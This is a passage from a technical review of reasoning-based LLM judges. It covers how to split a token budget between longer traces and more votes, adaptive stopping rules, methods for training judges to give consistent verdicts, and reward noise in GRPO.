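Here b(L) is the systematic error of a judge that writes traces of length L, and v(L) is the sampling variance of a single score. For a set of items, both terms are averages over the set.

Extra votes reduce only the second term, whereas longer traces can change both. The systematic error falls if the judge uses the extra length to recompute a step it would otherwise have accepted. It stays the same if the judge lacks the knowledge to assess the answer, and it can rise if further reasoning leads the judge to abandon a correct verdict. The variance v can also rise or fall, depending on whether further reasoning makes the traces' verdicts agree more or less. Even if v stays constant, longer traces increase the second term because fewer of them fit into the budget.

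In an invented example, short traces have L = 500, b = 0.20 and v = 0.15, and long traces have L = 4,000, b = 0.10 and v = 0.12. The table shows the expected squared error for several budgets:

| Budget in tokens | Short traces | Error | Long traces | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 0.059 | 1 | 0.130 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 0.049 | 2 | 0.070 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 0.046 | 3 | 0.050 |
| 16,000 | 32 | 0.045 | 4 | 0.040 |
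| 32,000 | 64 | 0.042 | 8 | 0.025 |

Setting the two errors equal gives the budget at which the better choice changes:

$$B^* = \frac{v_2L_2 - v_1L_1}{b_1^2 - b_2^2} = \frac{480 - 75}{0.04 - 0.01} = 13{,}500$$

Short traces with more votes give lower error than long traces on budgets below about 13,500 tokens, and long traces do better above that. In practice, long traces take the lead at 16,000 tokens, when the budget allows a fourth one. Beyond that point, additional short traces barely help, because their error can't fall below 0.04.

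The result depends heavily on how much systematic error the long traces remove. If they reduced b only to 0.15, the crossover would rise to about 23,000 tokens. If they didn't reduce b at all, short traces would have lower error at every budget, unless the longer reasoning also cut the variance more than eightfold.

The formula applies to averaged scores. With a majority vote, the error that remains after many samples is the share of items on which most traces are wrong. Longer reasoning reduces this remaining error only if it makes most traces correct on some of those items.

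### Prompts, prices and waiting time

The judge also has to read the prompt on every call. If the prompt has P tokens, and each uses c times as much of the budget as a generated token, the number of samples becomes K = B/(L + cP). The experiments in *BOSS* (2026) divide a token budget between writing solutions and comparing them, and they count the full prompt for every vote. The judge names the better of two solutions in at most four tokens, so nearly all the tokens counted for a vote come from the problem and both solutions.

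Counting prompt tokens the same as generated tokens often overstates their share of the budget. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that processing a prompt is 10 to 100 times faster per token than generation. Commercial prices differ less. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for six models, at which a generated token costs 3.2 to 8 times as much as a prompt token. A server that generates several traces from one prompt may also be able to process the prompt only once. Shuffling the answers to reduce position bias limits this saving, because the server can then reuse only its processing of the text before the first answer.

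Including prompt costs favours longer traces. If a 2,000-token prompt is billed at full price, a short call in the example counts as 2,500 tokens instead of 500, and a long one counts as 6,000 instead of 4,000. This lowers the crossover from 13,500 to 11,500 tokens. If the prompt is billed at a quarter of the price, the crossover is 13,000 tokens.

Drawing more samples takes less time than reasoning longer if the server has enough capacity to generate all the votes at once. In that case, 27 short traces could finish in about an eighth of the time that one long trace takes. Very long traces also require more computation per token, because a standard model processes all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that, in training for competitive programming, one step took around four hours on 256 graphics processors when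 responses averaged about 100,000 tokens.

### Longer traces and extra votes in judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests both ways of spending compute, but separately. To vary reasoning length, the researchers cut off the judge's thinking at a token limit, then gave it 100 tokens for a verdict. Higher limits improved accuracy on RewardBench for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is a somewhat harsh test of short reasoning, because the limit interrupts a judge whose training allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. A judge trained to reason briefly might lose less accuracy at low limits.

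Extra votes helped too. The next table gives accuracy in percent, or agreement with human raters in the case of PandaLM:

| Test | Votes | 7B, one trace | 7B, voting | 32B, one trace | 32B, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| PandaLM | 16 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Pairs from three knowledge and mathematics tests | 5 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
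| Best of 32 answers on the same three tests | 5 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 77.4 | 79.7 |

These gains of 0.7 to 3.0 points required roughly 5 or 16 times as many tokens. The thinking-budget results don't show whether spending the same tokens on longer traces would have produced larger gains, because they appear only as a graph and aren't matched to a number of votes.

A pairwise judge can also spend compute on more comparisons instead of more votes per comparison. To choose among eight answers, a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons, and a round robin in which every pair meets takes 28. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the number of judge calls worked out from those schedules:

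| Method | Judge calls | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one vote | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Round robin, one vote | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout, eight votes | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Round robin, eight votes | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Using 32 times as many calls raised accuracy by about half a percentage point. There was little left to gain, because a majority vote among the eight answers reached 86.8% without a judge, and a perfect judge would have reached 91.7%.

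Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. In *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters improved at first as its token limit rose, then levelled off, and its longer outputs became more repetitive. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues prompted a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to check every step of mathematical solutions. Its accurate traces were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while the inaccurate ones varied widely in length, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. At that length, the model was often repeating itself or still trying new approaches when it reached the token limit. Hard problems probably produce both long traces and wrong verdicts, so length isn't necessarily the cause of those errors. But a higher limit would do little for a trace that has started to repeat itself.

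A judge's training affects how well it uses extra tokens. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their verifiers on 1,000 short, correct traces. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model typically wrote 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and was much more accurate. They report that fine-tuning gave a 7.2% advantage over the prompted judge at equal token budgets on part of ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution.

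Reasoning can also greatly improve a judge that would otherwise use none. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) concerns omissions in AI-written clinical notes. With the same prompt, switching a judge from no reasoning to high-effort reasoning with a 12,000-token limit raised its score on 151 pairs from 0.546 to 0.669. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.059 to 0.189. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from lower systematic error, lower variance or both.

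*Hard2Verify* (2025) compares longer reasoning with voting more directly. The benchmark consists of frontier models' solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, with human labels for every step. The main score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.69 to 70.93 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.46 to 74.64.

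The researchers then tried to close this gap for gpt-oss-20B by majority voting. They generated 32 low-effort outputs per solution, randomly drew between 4 and 16 of them, and took a majority vote on each step. Voting did not meaningfully improve on a single output, and the judge stayed well below its high-effort score.

The study doesn't report token counts for the two settings, so their budgets may not have matched. This matters less because the score hardly changed with the number of votes. Unless a high-effort trace is more than 16 times as long as a low-effort one, the largest vote used at least as many tokens as a single high-effort trace and still scored lower.

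*Hard2Verify* explains the result by the sequential nature of checking steps, which makes longer thought about each step more useful than several rushed judgments. The budget model suggests a compatible reason. Weaker judges on this benchmark approve nearly every step, including the wrong ones, and voting can't correct an error that most low-effort traces miss. The result therefore applies to tasks where short reasoning has a large systematic error, and it may not hold for tasks such as comparing two chat replies.

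### Reasoning only where it pays

A developer can vary the reasoning length by item. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind GenRM-CoT) compared the reasoning and direct modes of three Qwen3 models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning raised accuracy most per extra token in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, accuracy rose little and sometimes fell because the longer reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.

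Reasoning also increased token use by different amounts on different datasets. On three datasets of preference pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning as without.

Zhang and colleagues trained a router, called RACER, to decide which pairs need reasoning. An embedding model turns the prompt and both answers into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts these into a probability of using the reasoning mode. Training maximizes the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost below a limit C, where 1 is the cost of a direct verdict. In its simplest form, the resulting rule is to reason about an item z when

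$$r_1(z) - r_0(z) > \lambda\,[c_1(z) - c_0(z)]$$

Here r is the chance of a correct verdict, c is the compute used, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for reasoning and direct judging. The number λ is the minimum gain in r required per extra unit of compute, and training raises it until average compute use fits the budget. Suppose reasoning raises r from 0.70 to 0.90 on a mathematics pair with 8 extra units of compute, and from 0.90 to 0.91 on a chat pair with 4 extra units. With λ = 0.01, the router would use reasoning only for the mathematics pair, because its gain of 0.20 is more than 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, while the chat pair's gain of 0.01 is less than 0.01 × 4 = 0.04.

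A router can exceed its compute budget when new items need longer reasoning than the training items did. RACER therefore gives more weight to examples that use more compute when it checks the budget, and to examples with wrong verdicts when it estimates accuracy. In one test, the researchers trained the router on the dataset with a cost ratio of 3.4 and applied it to the one with a ratio of 4.7. Giving more weight to the compute-heavy examples kept the router consistently within budget but lowered accuracy somewhat.

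On test data similar to the training data, RACER matched and often beat a judge that always reasons, using about half the compute. On the three benchmarks, with a compute limit of 4, it was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best competing router. Part of that lead may come from using more compute. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, RACER reached 90.0% accuracy at an average compute of 3.9, compared with 88.9% at 3.4 for its closest competitor. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, both used the same amount of compute and RACER still led by about a point. In another test of the 4-billion-parameter judge, raising the limit from 3 to 4 left accuracy unchanged at 86.7%.

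The router treats each mode's verdict as fixed and has no option to take several votes. It also needed 40,000 labelled pairs for training. A developer without them could use reasoning for mathematics and code and direct judging elsewhere, though this would miss the differences between items within a category.

### More solutions or more verifications

In best-of-N selection, the same tokens could instead go toward generating more candidate solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi et al.) compares two ways to use a fixed budget. The first uses the whole budget to generate solutions and returns the most common final answer. The second generates fewer solutions, has a generative verifier check each one several times, and returns the solution with the highest average score.

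With S solutions and V verifications of each, the cost in units of one solution is

$$C = S(1 + rV)$$

where r is the length of a verification relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier could write twice as much as the solver, so r = 2. Checking 16 solutions 32 times each then costs 16 × 65 = 1,040 units, enough for 1,040 solutions without verification. At equal numbers of solutions, the verifier looked very efficient, because it matched the majority vote with a quarter as many. Once the researchers included the cost of verification, it needed eight times as much compute to match the vote. A further improvement of 3.8% on MATH took 128 times as much.

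The pattern was similar for a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on a harder competition test. Verification needed four times the compute to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%. It helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer can be too rare to win a vote. The fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute of a prompted one to reach the same performance.

For large budgets, Singhi and colleagues estimated how both numbers should grow:

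$$S_{opt} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{opt} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With a budget ten times as large, the number of solutions should therefore increase about 3.7 times and the number of verifications per solution about 2.5 times. The exact exponents come from one model on one dataset, though the researchers found that the number of solutions should also grow faster than the number of verifications for other models. They fixed the maximum length of a verification, so the formulas show how to divide a budget between S and V but not how to choose L.

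Yang and colleagues also found that selecting an answer can be cheaper without a judge. In competition mathematics, they took three answers per problem from each of five models and applied different selection rules to the same answers. A judge that read all three picked a correct one in 186 of 292 cases. A majority vote did so in 182 and saved 12–21% of the total cost. In programming, running the candidates on the examples published with each task gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 for the judge. In 61 of the 77 cases that make up this gap, the judge failed to return a usable choice, and submitting the first available program would have recovered them at no cost.

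These alternatives require final answers that software can compare or programs it can run. Essays and advice contain neither, so a developer who needs to reward them has to use a judge.

### Indirect evidence from problem solving

More studies compare longer reasoning with repeated sampling in models that solve problems than in models that judge answers, and the results conflict.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that independent parallel samples outperform sequential attempts in mathematics and coding across several model families. It considers three explanations: sequential sampling has no step that combines the answers, its input grows longer, and the model explores fewer different solutions. The evidence points mainly to reduced exploration. A judge could have the same problem if it uses a longer trace to repeat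 its first impression of an answer, whereas a new trace might begin with a different step or criterion.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that longer reasoning beat repeated sampling when models had to carry out a long series of simple operations without a mistake. It compared a model using a chain of thought with the same model answering directly and voting over enough samples to match the chain of thought's average token count. Voting improved the direct answers only slightly, and they remained far worse than those reached with a chain of thought. Each step in such a task depends on the previous result, much as it does when checking a proof step by step.

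The mixed results in Yang and colleagues' study show how easily a comparison can go wrong when only the maximum budget is equal. Two of their methods had the same limit, four times the allowance for one answer. One generated three answers and chose among them, and the other had the model criticize and revise its first answer. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mathematics, they gave the following results:

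| Method | Accuracy | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| Critique and revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| Three answers and a choice | 86.7% | $0.176 |

Sampling three answers looks better than revision, but it uses almost twice as much compute. The difference is only four of the 60 problems, and each method was run once. For Qwen3-Next-80B, both methods scored 50.0%, slightly below a single answer.

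Voting may also help solvers more than judges. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and mistaken solutions often reach different ones, so the correct answer can win with well under half of the votes. A judge with only two possible verdicts lacks this advantage because all its mistakes on an item fall on the same wrong verdict. Results that favour parallel samples for solvers may therefore overstate how much voting helps a judge.

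The two approaches can also be combined. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* divides the budget among independent threads, each of which checks and revises its own work over several rounds. The equivalent for a judge would be several traces of moderate length. Under the budget model, this is also the better choice when the systematic error levels off early.

### Stopping when the vote is clear

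A fixed K wastes samples on easy items. Adaptive stopping avoids this by drawing a few traces first and continuing only while the vote is close.

The safest rule is to stop once the remaining votes can't change the result. With a maximum of nine votes, that happens when five agree. If the judge gives one verdict 95% of the time, the rule uses 5.3 votes on average. At 70% it uses 6.9, and at 50% it uses 7.5.

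Stopping earlier saves more but adds some risk of settling on the judge's less common verdict. Suppose a developer stops after three votes if they are unanimous and otherwise continues to nine. If the judge gives the same verdict on an item 95% of the time, the item needs 3.9 votes on average. If that figure is 70%, there is a 2.7% chance that the first three votes all go to the less common verdict and the developer accepts it.

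Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, developed a rule that keeps this risk below a chosen level ε. It was designed for models that solve problems. After each sample, it tests whether the leading answer is significantly ahead of the runner-up and of all the other answers combined, and it stops when both tests succeed. The expected number of samples is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

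where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. For a judge with two verdicts, $p_1 + p_2 = 1$, and ε = 0.1 gives these numbers:

| Probability of the more common verdict | Expected samples |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7 |
| 0.70 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 115 |
| 0.55 | 460 |

The guarantee requires extra samples because the rule has to work when p is unknown and remain valid no matter when it stops. At ε = 0.05 and p = 0.7, the formula gives 37 samples, whereas 15 would be enough for a developer who already knew p.

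It also shows only that the majority matches the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong. When the split is nearly even, it would take hundreds of traces to establish which verdict is slightly more common. It usually makes more sense to cap the votes at perhaps 10 or 20 and then record a tie or an average. If the verdicts keep disagreeing, longer traces may be a better use of the remaining tokens, provided they reduce the error on such items.

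Adaptive stopping is less suitable when the developer needs the average score itself. Under the rule that stops after three unanimous votes, an item with p = 0.7 gets an average of about 0.76, because sampling tends to end when the votes happen to agree. A fixed K avoids this bias. Drawing votes one at a time is also slower than sampling in parallel, so it's better to draw them in small batches.

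### Choosing L and K from a pilot run

A developer can estimate the terms of the budget model from a modest set of labelled items:

1. Collect about 150 items with trusted labels, chosen in the same way as for measuring variance, and note the type of task.
2. Choose three or four lengths, for example the reasoning-effort settings that the judge offers. Include the direct judge.
3. Sample eight traces per item at each setting. Record the tokens each call actually uses, because an effort setting or a limit doesn't fix the length. Decide what the system will do with outputs that have no verdict.
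4. For each setting, estimate v as the average variance between the eight scores of an item. Then take the squared gap between each item's average score and its label, average this over the items, and subtract v/8. The result estimates b². The subtraction matters, because the average of eight scores still contains noise. In the invented example, the short traces would show an average squared gap of about 0.059, of which 0.019 is noise and 0.040 is systematic error.
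5. Calculate the cost of one call, including the prompt at its actual price, and predict the error for each setting with the formula b² + v × cost/B. Use only whole numbers of traces.
6. Check the two or three best combinations by drawing K of the saved traces at random and applying the intended voting rule. Measure what the application needs, such as the share of correct verdicts or the quality of the answer that best-of-N selects. An error that raises all scores equally increases b but doesn't change which answer wins.
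7. Repeat the comparison for each type of task. If mathematics needs long traces and chat doesn't, use different settings for them.
8. Resample the items to see how uncertain the differences are. If two settings are too close to separate, take the cheaper or faster one.

With traces of 500 and 4,000 tokens and a 2,000-token prompt, a pilot of 150 items at two settings uses 5.4 million generated tokens and 4.8 million prompt tokens. The pilot would cost about eight dollars at the peak rates that Yang and colleagues list for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

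## Training a judge to give steadier verdicts

Voting uses extra compute for every verdict. Training uses extra compute once, and can reduce the same noise by making traces that lead to one verdict more probable. If training raises a judge's probability of choosing A from 0.70 to 0.95, two calls disagree 9.5% of the time instead of 42%. This is an improvement only if A is the better answer. If B is better, the judge is now wrong 95% of the time instead of 70%, and the error is harder to notice because the verdicts are more consistent.

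### Three ways to train on written reasoning

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, made an early comparison of training methods. They used Llama-3.1-8B as a pairwise judge and trained it on pairs of answers with a known winner, in three ways:

- STaR-SFT takes its name from an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The judge writes a trace and a verdict for each pair. The researchers discard the traces with a wrong verdict and fine-tune the judge to reproduce the rest.
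- STaR-DPO also uses the wrong traces. It matches a trace that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to favour the first.
- The rationalizer method tells a model which answer won and asks it to explain why. The judge then learns to write that explanation and the verdict without knowing the winner in advance.

DPO stands for direct preference optimization. Its loss for one pair of traces is

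$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(v_w)}{\pi_{ref}(v_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(v_l)}{\pi_{ref}(v_l)}\right)$$

Here $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the right and wrong traces with their verdicts, π is the judge's probability of writing each one, and $\pi_{ref}$ is that probability under a fixed reference copy of the judge. The function σ is the sigmoid, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the right trace becomes more probable relative to the wrong one.

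Each method ran for three iterations on successive thirds of the data. One dataset, UltraInteract, covers mathematics, code and logic, and the other, UltraFeedback, covers general requests. The table gives accuracy after the third iteration, in percent:

| Training data | Method | Same dataset, 1 vote | Same dataset, 32 votes | RewardBench, 1 vote | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
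| UltraInteract | STaR-SFT | 78.10 | 80.10 | 70.45 | 72.03 |
| UltraInteract | STaR-DPO | 85.58 | 90.23 | 74.36 | 79.20 |
| UltraInteract | Rationalizer | 90.39 | 90.77 | 58.19 | 58.16 |
| UltraFeedback | STaR-SFT | 66.10 | 67.38 | 75.48 | 77.05 |
| UltraFeedback | STaR-DPO | 72.08 | 73.58 | 79.23 | 82.60 |
| UltraFeedback | Rationalizer | 71.23 | 73.22 | 67.62 | 69.48 |

On UltraInteract, a single verdict from the rationalizer was as accurate as the majority of 32 verdicts from STaR-DPO. A developer who only judges material like the training data could therefore make one judge call instead of 32. But on RewardBench, the same rationalizer was far worse than either of the other judges.

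### Why a small voting gain doesn't prove steadiness

If a judge gave the same verdict in every call, voting would change nothing, so the rationalizer's tiny gains on UltraInteract suggest steady verdicts. But gains and losses can also cancel. Let a be the probability that one verdict on an item is correct. With many votes, accuracy on the item goes to 1 if a is above one half and to 0 if it is below, so the total gain is

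$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-a)\,\mathbf{1}_{a>1/2}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a\,\mathbf{1}_{a<1/2}\big]$$

The first term counts the errors that voting removes, and the second counts the correct verdicts that the majority outvotes. Suppose a judge is right 79% of the time on 58% of the items and 29% of the time on the other 42%. Its accuracy is 58% with either one vote or 32, like the rationalizer's on RewardBench, but two calls to the judge would disagree on about 37% of the items.

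A large gain from voting is more informative than a small one because it sets a higher minimum for a judge's instability. STaR-DPO gained 4.65 points on UltraInteract, so at least 4.65% of its single verdicts differed from the majority. A small gain doesn't set a maximum, but high accuracy does. The rationalizer was 90.39% accurate on UltraInteract, so two of its calls can disagree on at most 19% of the items, and its verdicts there were probably quite steady. An accuracy of 58%, as on RewardBench, gives no useful limit.

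Training on explanations written for a known answer doesn't always make a judge's verdicts steadier, either. When trained on UltraFeedback, the rationalizer gained 2.0 points from voting on that dataset, slightly more than STaR-DPO did.

The weak RewardBench score mostly reflects systematic error. A majority vote over 32 samples removes most of the sampling noise, so the judge usually gives the wrong verdict on most of the 42% of pairs that the vote gets wrong. The untrained model, voting the same way, scored 76.6% in RewardBench's reasoning category and 78.0% on the rest, so training on UltraInteract introduced a large systematic error.

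Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too different from what the judge would write on its own, so that on unfamiliar tasks it wrote traces unlike any it had learned from. Their other results support this only in part. A judge that learned from GPT-4's traces in its first iteration scored 69.58% on RewardBench, and two more iterations on its own traces raised its score to 78.29%. But when the first traces came from a larger Llama model, two more iterations of the same kind lowered the score from 77.09% to 63.43%.

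Another possibility is that the rationalizer learned to recognize winners by superficial features and then add a justification. Models trained on UltraInteract without any written reasoning had similar results. They reached about 94% on that dataset, but the best of them scored 70.8% in RewardBench's reasoning category, below the untrained judge. An explanation written for a known answer doesn't have to include the checks needed to find that answer, so a judge could learn to imitate such explanations without learning to check anything. The experiments don't test this directly.

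### Rewarding agreement between samples

All three methods require known correct verdicts. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the training signal from the judge's agreement with itself. It trains the judge with GRPO, using eight rollouts for each pair of answers, and each rollout is a critique with a verdict.

The answer reward begins with a provisional label for the pair. Let $y_j$ be +1 if rollout j prefers the second answer and -1 if it prefers the first. The label combines the average of the current verdicts with a memory score, which is the average of the labels that the pair received earlier in training:

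$$\hat y = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + s_{memory}\right)$$

A rollout earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and -1 if it doesn't. If the sum is exactly zero, it doesn't indicate which verdict to favour, so all the rollouts earn 0.

Suppose the judge picks the second answer in three of the eight rollouts and the first in five. The current average is -0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the label is the second answer. The three rollouts in the minority then receive +1, and the five in the majority receive -1.

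The critique reward favours critiques that resemble one another. Software ranks the critiques by how similar their embeddings are to those of the others, and the top-ranked ones earn an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the label. An output in an invalid format gets -5.

GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so even this small bonus can have a large effect. If six rollouts match the label and two don't, the 0.1 bonus equals about 0.11 standard deviations. If all eight match and four get the bonus, the bonus is the only difference in reward and equals two standard deviations. Under standard GRPO, groups with unanimous verdicts therefore train the judge only towards its most typical critique, whether or not the verdict is right.

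Liang and colleagues mainly compared their method with ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards agreement with human labels. They report an average gain of 1.5% over it. Their results for four base models show gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points, which average 1.3. This is a good result for a method that replaces the human labels in its reward. The researchers still used the labels before training, to remove every pair on which all eight of the untrained judge's verdicts matched the human label.

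The evidence for greater consistency is mostly about the order of the answers. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, they counted the pairs that it judged correctly in both orders, at temperature zero:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.7 | 50.0 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning | 71.4 | 51.1 | 61.3 |
| ConsistRM | 74.2 | 56.1 | 65.2 |

On RewardBench, ConsistRM beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.3 points when each pair appeared in one order, but by 2.8 points when each pair appeared in both orders. So most of the improvement on that benchmark came from lower sensitivity to order. These results don't measure repeatability, because the judge gave only one greedy verdict for each order.

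A second test varied the number of votes from 1 to 16. ConsistRM's accuracy kept rising with more votes, while ordinary fine-tuning gained less. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but a judge whose verdicts were already steady would gain almost nothing from more votes. The rise shows that voting works well with this judge and that its samples still disagree on a fair number of pairs.

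### When agreement is a poor guide to correctness

The method assumes that the verdict a judge gives most often is usually right. This held in the experiments, where the labels agreed with human preferences on 80.25% of pairs at the start and on 91.5% after 320 training steps. Removing the wrong labels and retraining barely changed the average score, from 73.5 to 73.3, so the errors did little harm at this rate.

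The assumption fails on items where a single verdict is right less than half the time. If it is right 45% of the time, the majority of eight rollouts is wrong in 48% of cases, right in 26%, and tied in the rest. Each round of training on these labels makes a wrong label more likely in the next round. For example, if training lowers the judge's accuracy on the item to 30%, the majority is wrong in 81% of cases and right in 6%.

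How often a reward for agreement teaches a judge wrong verdicts depends on the task. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3 models for most of their experiments. Yang, Hou and Yang tested voting on misleading pairs, where the smallest judge from the same model family was wrong more often than right even with five votes. Rewarding agreement on those pairs would have taught it mostly wrong verdicts.

ConsistRM's memory is meant to guard against a bad majority in any one round, and it seems to work on average. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 73.5 to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's 70.9. However, the memory can also preserve an early mistake. If a pair's only earlier label is wrong, its memory score is -1 instead of +1. Even if all eight new verdicts are correct, the sum is zero and no rollout receives a reward. On the next pass the memory score is -0.5, and at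 least seven of the eight verdicts must be correct to reverse the label. Training made only four passes over the data, which leaves few chances to correct such mistakes.

Agreement between critiques is even weaker evidence. When Liang and colleagues added a reward for the least typical critiques, average accuracy over two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.8, and they conclude that similar critiques reflect a more reliable consensus. But accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.3 to 81.2. The whole loss came from JudgeBench, where accuracy fell by 5.5 points, or about 19 of 350 pairs.

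A related proposal, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), compares two reward models within a model that judges its own answers. One works by written judgment, and the other is implied by the model's DPO training. The paper argues that a reliable preference label should be the same under both. Comparing them can catch errors that only one makes, but because both belong to the same model, they may share some errors.

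### Rewards for the same verdict in either order

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to be both consistent and correct, using 22,000 synthetic pairs with known labels. For chat prompts, a model writes the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. For mathematics, the worse answer is one with a wrong result. The judge sees each pair in both orders within the same training batch. The consistency reward is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer both times, so a judge that always prefers the first answer gets 0.

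With the 8-billion-parameter judge, this reward lowered the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on PPE Correctness and from 27.7% to 26.0% on JudgeBench. The comparison is with a judge that saw both orders in training but earned a separate reward for each correct verdict. The accuracies in each order make it possible to work out what happened to the unstable pairs on PPE Correctness:

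| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Both orders in training | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Consistency reward added | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

The consistency reward moved 10.6% of the pairs out of the middle column. Fewer than half of those became consistently right, and the rest became consistently wrong. Although the judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it became more consistent on new pairs without becoming more accurate. Its accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%.

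A developer who runs the judge on both orders of a pair of responses can treat the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. But if the judge picks the wrong response both times, the developer can't detect the error from its output.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge from the same pairs, giving it a reward of 1 when it scored the better answer higher. The order of the answers can't affect such a judge, but it can give both the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version did so on 9.4% of the PPE Correctness pairs.

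The experiments did not measure agreement across repeated samples. The results on answer order come from greedy decoding, and the results from repeated samples are reported only as accuracy after voting or averaging. On PPE, the pairwise judge with 70 billion parameters rose from 69.6% to 70.4% with 32 votes, and the pointwise one rose from 57.9% with a single sample to 70.0% with 32 averaged scores. Averaging also breaks ties, so the pointwise gain can't be used to estimate the noise.

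*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to ignore a wider range of irrelevant features, namely the order, length and format of the answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it applies DPO to pairs of judgments on the same item. The preferred judgment comes from a stronger teacher model, and the other comes from the judge itself or a weaker model. The judge can therefore inherit the teacher's systematic errors.

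A final GRPO stage is supposed to make pointwise scores agree with pairwise verdicts, but the published reward formula compares each output with reference scores, not with the judge's other outputs. If the reference scores are 8 for answer A and 6 for answer B, a judge that picks A in the pairwise format earns the full 2 points. If it then scores both answers 7, it earns 1 point for each, even though the tie contradicts its preference for A. The reward therefore promotes consistency only insofar as it promotes accuracy in both formats.

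FairJudge's verdicts in the two formats agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for its base model, so about a third still conflicted. Its accuracy, measured by agreement with human raters on the PandaLM test set, also rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, which makes it less likely that the judge just became more consistent in its errors. Like the J1 study, this one doesn't report agreement across repeated calls with identical input.

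### Checks for a trainer

Because none of these studies measured repeatability directly, a trainer who wants a steadier judge has to do so. The untrained judge and every saved version should go through the same tests:

1. Set aside labelled items from the training tasks and from at least one kind of task that the training data leaves out.
2. Call the judge about ten times on each item, with the same controls as in any measurement of sampling variance.
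3. Compute the accuracy of a single verdict, the accuracy of the majority and the flip rate, separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.
4. Count the items on which at least nine of ten verdicts are wrong. If the flip rate falls while this count rises, training has turned noise into systematic error.
5. Before rewarding agreement, check how often unanimous verdicts are correct for each type of task. Leave out the types where they are often wrong, or use labels there.

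Running these tests during training, not only at the end, is important. Over three iterations of training on UltraInteract, the rationalizer's single-vote accuracy on that dataset rose from 84.31% to 88.19% and then 90.39%, while its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 67.04% to 60.28% and then 58.19%. A trainer who checked only UltraInteract would have kept the third version, which was the least accurate of the three on unfamiliar material.

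## Using a reasoning judge's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning

Training a judge rarely removes all of its noise, and the remaining noise enters the reward when the judge scores another model's rollouts. In GRPO, the damage depends on how large this noise is compared with the real differences in quality between rollouts for the same prompt.

### From a noisy score to a wrong update

GRPO converts the reward $R_i$ of each rollout into an advantage:

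$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

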